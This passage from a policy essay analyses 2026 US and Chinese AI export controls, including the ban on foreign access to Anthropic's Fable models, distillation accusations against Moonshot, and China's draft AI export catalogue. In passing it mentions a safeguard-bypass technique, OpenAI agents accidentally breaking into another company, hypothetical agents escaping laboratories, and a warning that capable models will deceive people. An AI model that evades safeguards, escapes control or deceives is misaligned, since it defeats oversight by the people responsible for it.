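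The regulation fits the order badly, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. A more basic problem is that Fable's customers never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, while the weights stay where they are. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

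The government's best reply is that selling access to a model might amount to handing over part of the technology. A customer who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review points out, however, that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them.

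Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers, such as code for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That theory would support blocking those answers, but not stopping a Canadian from using Fable to check a contract, unless the safeguards were so weak that only a ban would work.

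An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

Officials outside the Commerce Department had little chance to object. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had tested those models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They were right to ask, because a developer has to know the standard to meet it.

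### Foreigners as a stand-in for danger

Anthropic did not offer its models in China, including Hong Kong, even before the order (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The people abroad who lost legal access were therefore mostly in countries friendly to the United States.

A nationality check mainly stops people who tell the truth about their nationality. The best argument for a worldwide ban is that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese spy could pose as a customer in Singapore. But a spy who can set up a false company in Singapore can also set one up in Delaware, and so evade the worldwide ban too.

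The legal definition of a foreign person adds to the difficulty because it leaves out lawful permanent residents of the United States. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, a Russian citizen with a green card could have kept access, as could American criminals, but a British citizen on a work visa could not. Those who lost access included foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards.

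The government soon adopted a better criterion. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An engineer from India at an approved power company could now use the model, while an American at an unapproved one could not. Access depended on what users did and who was accountable for them, which are much better guides to the danger than nationality.

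### How access returned

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, in countries that Anthropic serves | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public again | Approved American organisations, with talks under way on the rest |

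On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that, it says, blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

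Ordinary customers abroad lost access to Fable for less than three weeks, but foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to further talks with Anthropic about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed.

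Allied politicians paid more attention to that power than to the length of the ban. In Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a foreign supplier could unplug a dependent nation overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked only that trusted partners take part in decisions about such controls.

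The order hurt an American company and helped its foreign competitors, so it is a poor example of protectionism disguised as security. Some observers suspected a different motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration was easing chip exports to China while cutting off close allies (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

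The order may also have weakened human control, even though strengthening it would be the order's best justification. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the shutdown, when the company released a new version of its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Gordon quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected companies and governments to look at capable Chinese models and other alternatives until Washington explained its criteria. A customer who moves from Fable to a downloaded model is safe from a sudden ban, but no developer is then watching for misuse or able to withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

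On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. The executive order of 2 June describes such cooperation as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure. A company can still decline, but it risks getting a letter like Anthropic's.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

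Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Fable on a large scale to build K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported that he made the claims in a social media post. American officials talked of an investigation and possible sanctions.

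Kratsios and his colleagues mixed complaints about property and security, and the argument from human control would add a complaint about safety. Each complaint needs its own evidence and leads to a different remedy.

| Kind of claim | What it alleges | What would show it | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, against Anthropic's terms of service | Anthropic's records of suspicious accounts | Closing the accounts or suing |
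| Security | Moonshot obtained chips that American rules deny it | Records from suppliers and data centres | Penalties for breaking export controls |
| Safety | Kimi K3 is too dangerous to publish as an open-weight model | Tests of Kimi K3 itself | Testing all such models before release |

According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the company had had time to do so. Fable was on sale for about three days before the June order and about two weeks after it, so customers had less than three weeks to use it before Kimi K3 came out. That is probably too little time to build such a large model from scratch, but it might be enough to improve one that was nearly finished. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models,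 which had been on sale for months.

Even if Moonshot did all of this, breaking a supplier's terms of service isn't in itself a threat to national security. It would harm Anthropic by letting a competitor partly copy a model that Anthropic spent a great deal to build. Officials could argue that distillation lets a rival state catch up without the chips it cannot buy, but that argument again relies on the questionable assumption that a technological lead is the same as security. The claim about chips is stronger because investigators can find out whether someone broke an existing rule.

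In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also mentioned the very short time between the releases of the American and Chinese models. The ministry objected to the "politicization and instrumentalization" of technology trade but did not use its usual phrase about overstretching national security, perhaps because the Americans were mainly talking about theft.

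The reply's strongest point is about the missing evidence. Its remark about American companies helps Moonshot less. If distillation is normal practice, Moonshot's competitors cannot fairly complain about it, but Moonshot is also more likely to have done it. The ministry also offered no evidence for its own accusation and did not answer the allegation about chips in Thailand.

A complaint about safety would be the one most closely connected to human control, but it does not appear in the reported accusations. A model trained on Fable's answers could pick up some of Fable's abilities without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses with Fable. The same danger would exist if Moonshot had built Kimi K3 entirely by itself with legal chips, or if an American developer had released an open-weight model with the same abilities. A government that feared this danger would test all such models,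 wherever their developers were based.

Sanctions imposed after publication would do little to reduce that danger. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary published on ChinaTechNews, argues that a US ban on Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage because everyone else could still use them. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its response to the accidental break-in by agents from OpenAI, another American company. A ban on Chinese models would have removed one of the tools it used.

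### A channel for AI incidents

Governments can also share limits or warnings instead of imposing restrictions on each other. Trump and Xi took a small step towards this at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. On 26 September the two governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's English account of their November meeting still used "AI".

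Such a channel would mainly help prevent dangerous misunderstandings, and it would not restrict anyone's access to anything. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform in July instead of an American one, Chinese officials might have blamed American intelligence. The US government could have used the channel to tell them promptly that it was an accident.

In that case, however, Washington would have had nothing to tell them for about a week, because OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible. Beijing might be just as slow, since its guidelines on agents do not specify whom a developer should notify. A channel between governments is useful only if companies notice their accidents and report them quickly. It is also unclear what counts as an incident, because the one-page Chinese statement on the summit gave few details.

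It is unclear what the November dialogue produced. That month, MacCarthy thought it still seemed on track. The closest thing to a known result is the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which only the American side has reported.

### Proposals to slow development

Many people at AI companies want to limit how fast models improve as well as who can use them. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

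Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

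Rules based on what a model can do avoid the problem of using nationality as a sign of danger. They could also apply to tests inside a laboratory.

American rules have a weakness in that they bind only American developers. If Anthropic waits 90 days and Moonshot does not, Moonshot gets 90 days to catch up. Supporters of export controls might see that as a reason to keep chips scarce in China during a slowdown, but Chinese officials would then have reason to suspect that the slowdown was never meant to apply to both countries. An agreement would need a way to check what each side's laboratories were doing.

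Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were seeking rules that would suit them and burden their competitors. His charge resembles Xi's complaint about national security, except that it accuses companies rather than states and the pretext is safety. Critics have to test it in a similar way, by checking whether the rule reduces a real danger and whether a small developer could comply with it.

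### Would China accept shared limits?

MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists that it reads as showing a readiness to cooperate. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. That July Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework as soon as possible. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments agreed that many AI risks are best addressed through international cooperation.

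The statements have some weight because they come from senior people and go back years, mostly to before the Shanghai speech. Chinese officials were therefore discussing the subject before their own models became competitive. Some scientists who lead China's AI safety network go much further than the politicians. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and Yi Zeng told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

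A sceptic would point out that these are only statements, and that China gives up little by calling for a global framework that does not yet exist. MIRI's collection is also selective. It quotes Xi's demand in Shanghai that AI stay under human control but omits the next sentence, in which he urged countries to oppose overstretching national security. A reader of the whole paragraph might conclude that Xi's conditions for cooperation include an end to American restrictions. Apart from the content rules, Chinese officials have not so far required their own developers to sacrifice much for human control.

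There is also doubt about the American side. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds "Don't count them out either", appeared shortly before the September summit. Fears of catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the agenda. Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation is a poor basis for negotiating limits.

In its statement on Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of hegemonic behaviour, threatened countermeasures, and then asked for more dialogue on AI. Optimists can say that China kept its offer of talks open during a bitter dispute, while sceptics can say that Beijing treats the talks as something it can withhold if Washington imposes sanctions.

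The incident channel could provide better evidence than further speeches. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and Beijing told Washington before the Americans found out, Beijing would be accepting embarrassment, and perhaps new restrictions on its companies, for the sake of a shared limit. The same would be true of Washington if it disclosed an escape from an American laboratory.

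## China's own security restrictions on AI

On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Less than three months later, Xi urged other countries to oppose overstretching national security in AI. The Manus order is one of several recent Chinese measures that restrict foreign access to AI technology, or to the people and materials needed for it. The government announced some of these measures, but others are known only from press reports.

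### The Manus order

Manus moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. On 8 January, China's Commerce Ministry said that it and other departments would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

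In a one-sentence order, the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus "in accordance with laws and regulations" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to the translation in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). The order did not name Meta or describe any danger. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (MLex, 2026).

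China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus under its measures on security reviews of foreign investment, in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported use of the measures to block a foreign purchase in Chinese AI. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the NDRC had referred to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company. It concluded that moving abroad does not free a start-up from Chinese review if its founders, core technology or research still have ties to the mainland.

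The order may have come too late to keep the technology in China. When Meta announced the purchase, it said the two teams were already "deeply integrated", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Even if Meta returns the shares, its engineers will keep what they learned from their new colleagues. The order may do more to discourage future sales, and Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that it would have a chilling effect on China's AI sector.

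China blocked Meta from acquiring Manus with a one-sentence order that did not explain the security risk. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) suggests that Beijing was worried about the transfer of advanced technology. That could mean it feared a military rival or did not want to lose a valuable company. American officials are poorly placed to object to the secrecy after the forced sale of Grindr, though the danger in that case was easy to see.

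### Researchers, overseas deals and foreign chips

In March 2026, while officials were reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus, the authorities barred Manus's co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The press has also reported wider travel curbs on leading AI specialists at private companies. Chinese law allows exit bans for several reasons, including danger to national security and unresolved legal cases, so the reason for a ban cannot be inferred from the ban alone. Exit bans are also a blunt way to protect technology, because they stop researchers from attending conferences or visiting relatives abroad as well as from joining competitors.

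In early June the government cited national security in issuing new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, calls the rules sweeping and says the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Officials had previously relied on reversing a sale after it was completed, which is expensive for everyone involved, and the new rules should let them step in earlier.

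China also limits technology imports. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The government did not publish this guidance, so outsiders can't check its legal basis or exceptions.

The reported ban on foreign chips has a security rationale. The Cyberspace Administration had questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20 a few months earlier, and Washington had shown that it could stop chip sales overnight. But the ban also looks like industrial policy, which is a complaint Chinese officials make about American security measures. It covers all foreign suppliers, as the 2014 ownership rule for bank firewalls did, and it guarantees customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Xi's own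 complaint was about holding back AI in other countries, which the ban does not do.

### Rare earths and blacklists

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, and China dominates their supply. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced much wider controls on exporting them. The ministry would review export applications case by case if they involved making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. It justified the controls by citing the metals' "important uses" in the military field and China's duty to prevent the spread of weapons.

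The controls also applied outside China. A foreign company could need Chinese permission to sell another foreign company a product containing Chinese material. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that only the United States had previously claimed such reach for its export controls, and that China had strongly criticised it for this. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, repeated the criticism when Washington blacklisted more Chinese companies on 8 October, a day before the rare-earth announcement. It accused Washington of continuing to "overstretch the concept of national security" and of "long-arm jurisdiction".

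China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi reached an agreement. Older controls on rare earths and other critical materials stayed in place. SIPRI found that these went well beyond international lists and covered some materials most countries do not consider military. European importers complained of long delays and of having to supply details such as photographs of their production lines. The dispute between Beijing and Washington therefore delayed magnet deliveries to a carmaker in Germany.

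The ministry has also copied the American practice of blacklisting companies. On 22 June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities. The same day the Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. MOFCOM (2026) said that China was safeguarding national security, meeting its non-proliferation duties and responding to Washington's "egregious practice" of listing Chinese firms as military companies.

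These reasons do not fit together well. If the ten companies were dangerous, China should have stopped supplying them before Washington listed anyone, and should keep refusing whatever Washington does next. A month later, the European Union put 14 companies from the Chinese mainland and Hong Kong on a sanctions list. The next day, China restricted exports to 14 European entities, again citing non-proliferation (MOFCOM, 2026). The matching numbers suggest that officials were trying to match the EU's sanctions rather than identify the buyers most likely to misuse Chinese goods.

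### Foreign access to Chinese models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Three unnamed people said the Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and that NDRC officials, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Two of them said the limits might cover both closed and open models and apply only to future ones. One said officials had also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. The ministry and the companies did not comment.

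The Straits Times also describes a system of tiers that legal experts proposed at a roundtable in May, separate from the ministry's meetings. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information with the authorities. More advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or remain unreleased.

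Those proposals conflict with the speech Xi gave in Shanghai ten days after the report, in which he called on countries to encourage open source and sharing. A rule that kept the best Chinese models in China would leave countries such as Brazil and Indonesia with older models and give them a reason to doubt future Chinese promises of openness.

The ministry responded on 16 October by publishing a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad or may sell only with a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministry appears not to have published a final version by early December.

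The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. It would also ban exports of agents made for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for AI that helps find software flaws, the ability of Mythos that most worried Washington. Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that they would also need one for models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over that size. Parameters are easy to count, but a smaller model might still be better at hacking.

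How strictly the draft treats a model in the licensed group depends on how foreigners would get it. The ministry's spokesperson set out the differences in an interview published by Xinhua:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Not a technology export |
| Puts a light version on a customer's device | Not a technology export |
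| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Technology that is already public is exempt, so the draft would not affect copies of Kimi K3. The ministry seems to have settled most of the conflict with Xi's speech in favour of openness. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, the exemptions could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. Still, a developer would apparently have to notify the ministry before publishing a very large model, which would give officials a chance to discourage the release.

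The spokesperson justified the AI controls with Xi's phrases from July, saying they would keep AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控), deal with its "inherent and secondary risks" and, in Chan's translation, ensure "that AI remains under human control". China's government has therefore officially argued that keeping AI under human control can justify export restrictions. Its diplomats can no longer easily say that this is an improper reason for an American restriction, though they can still object that a particular restriction doesn't help to keep AI under control.

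The exemption for selling access fits a concern with loss of control, since the model stays in the developer's hands. On this point the draft is more careful than the American order of June. Its treatment of open source fits that concern poorly. Developers would get almost immediate approval to publish a model's weights to the whole world, but a private copy for a bank in Jakarta would need an ordinary licence, even though the developer would know who had it and could set conditions. A government chiefly concerned with loss of control would reverse those two rules. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep winning users abroad while stopping foreign companies from obtaining technology that China has not chosen to share.

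The ministry also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose signatories include Russia and Iran. Membership shows how friendly a government is to China's project, but is little help in predicting whether people there would misuse the technology.

One part of the October announcement, already in force, requires exporters to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies, including when a foreign party takes ownership or control of the Chinese business that holds them. A company like Manus would now have to notify the ministry before selling itself to a foreign buyer like Meta.

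### The charge of inconsistency

| Measure | Legal basis | Official reason | How outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Export Control Law of 2020 | Military uses, non-proliferation | Official announcement |
| No foreign chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | Unpublished guidance | None known | Press reports |
| Manus order, April 2026 | Measures on foreign investment reviews | None, beyond "laws and regulations" | Official order |
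| Travel curbs on AI specialists, 2026 | Not announced | None known | Press reports |
| Rules on overseas deals, June 2026 | New government rules | National security | Official rules |
| Listing of American firms, June 2026 | Export Control Law and a Finance Ministry notice | Security, non-proliferation and retaliation | Official announcements |
| Limits on AI technology, October 2026 | Foreign Trade Law and rules on technology exports | Keeping AI secure, controllable and under human control | Official draft; press reports of earlier talks |

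Critics say that China imposes the kind of technology restrictions it condemns in other countries. It sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that criticised "undue restrictions" on the peaceful use of technology. Over the same years it built an export control system with blacklists, a watch list and rules that apply abroad, much of it modelled on the American system. SIPRI judges that China has used its system in "retaliatory and coercive" ways, but adds that China is not alone in this. Five days after publishing its own draft restrictions on AI, the ministry again opposed American ones, as Beijing Review reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

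Xi's speech objected to overstretching national security, not to every security restriction on technology, so a narrow Chinese restriction against a real danger would be consistent with it. A ban on exporting software that writes malicious code by itself is probably such a restriction. The ministry also asked for comments before finishing the catalogue, which Washington did not do with its November rule. The charge is much stronger against the wide rare-earth controls, the reported ban on foreign chips and the unexplained Manus order.

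Chinese officials often reply that they are only answering American measures. A state may reasonably impose a restriction to get an unfair one lifted, and the June listing openly had this purpose. But retaliation is a different reason from security. A government that offers to drop a measure in exchange for a concession shows that it can accept the danger the measure was meant to prevent. The same objection applies to Washington's paid licences for the H200.

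The Manus order is hard to defend as retaliation. The NDRC did not connect it to any American measure, and the buyer was a private company, not the US government. A defender could fairly say that China was claiming an equal right, since American reviewers have blocked Chinese purchases for years. But a right that both countries have is a weak basis for accusing one of them of abuse. Officials cannot defend the October draft as retaliation either, because the ministry insists that the revision is routine and aimed at no country.

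The ministry's other common defence of its controls is non-proliferation, meaning that China must keep dangerous goods from people who would use them to make weapons. Some controls, such as those on nuclear materials, clearly serve this purpose. The rare-earth controls serve it less well because they cover more than the international control lists do, and because China lifted the broadest of them for a year as part of a trade agreement.

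This defence fails almost completely for Manus. If the start-up had technology that could help build weapons, export control law was the obvious tool, and investigators were reportedly looking into a possible breach. Yet the NDRC used an investment review, which does not require officials to show that anyone exported anything sensitive. Manus sold a general-purpose agent to the public, including foreigners, so a customer who wanted to misuse it did not have to buy the company.

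The best reply is that keeping one's own technology differs from stopping somebody else's development. China refused to let Meta buy the Manus team, but Meta can still build agents and has the money and engineers to assemble another team. A Chinese laboratory that can't get advanced chips currently has no such alternative, so the chip controls harm the other side far more than the Manus order does.

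But American officials can describe the chip controls in the same way. Nvidia designs its chips in California, so on this view Washington is merely declining to share them. The distinction does count against American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines, which are not American products. It counts equally against China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, which would have controlled trade between foreign companies. If restrictions are judged by the harm they do to the other side, withholding a material that buyers can hardly get elsewhere is much more like withholding chips than refusing to sell a start-up.

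China's right to keep Manus is also doubtful. The company had left for Singapore ten months before the order, and its owners had agreed to sell. Beijing based its claim on where the founders came from and where they had done their early work. The claim has some merit, since a start-up that developed its product in China shouldn't be able to avoid Chinese law by changing its address just before a sale. But if Chinese origin alone is enough, Beijing could make the same claim over an engineer's work for life. Washington's June order, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees because of their nationality, had a similar fault.

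Some Chinese commentators defend the restrictions on openly economic grounds. Cui Fan, a trade professor whom Global Times interviewed, said the October catalogue would safeguard China's "economic and technological rights and interests" and prevent others from "cherry-picking" its best technology. The catalogue's principles let officials prohibit exports for the sake of "the public interest, or public morality" as well as security, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, CSET's translation of the 2025 version. Cui's reason is very close to the American aim of technological superiority, which Chinese officials regard as proof that the chip controls are not really about security.

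### What inconsistency would and would not prove

If China overstretches national security itself, its complaints are less persuasive. Other governments may suspect that Beijing objects only to restrictions aimed at China. They can fairly ask it to publish its reasons for the Manus order, or to narrow its rare-earth controls, before they support a rule that would bind them. Xi's phrase would also be less useful as a basis for negotiation, because neither side could tell which restrictions China was willing to give up.

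China's restrictions don't make American ones any better. The cap on H200 sales would fit the danger just as poorly if Beijing had welcomed Meta's purchase of Manus. Both governments may be overstretching the idea of national security. Officials change the subject when they defend their own restrictions by pointing to the other country's, as when an American official answers a complaint about chips by citing rare earths, or a Chinese official answers a question about Manus by citing chips.

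A speaker's inconsistency also doesn't weaken the same complaint when others make it. A Malaysian data-centre owner who loses business under the American rule of November has not restricted anyone's access to rare earths, nor has a German manufacturer that waits months for a Chinese licence. Their objections deserve more weight than either great power's, because they would gain from a rule that limited both powers.
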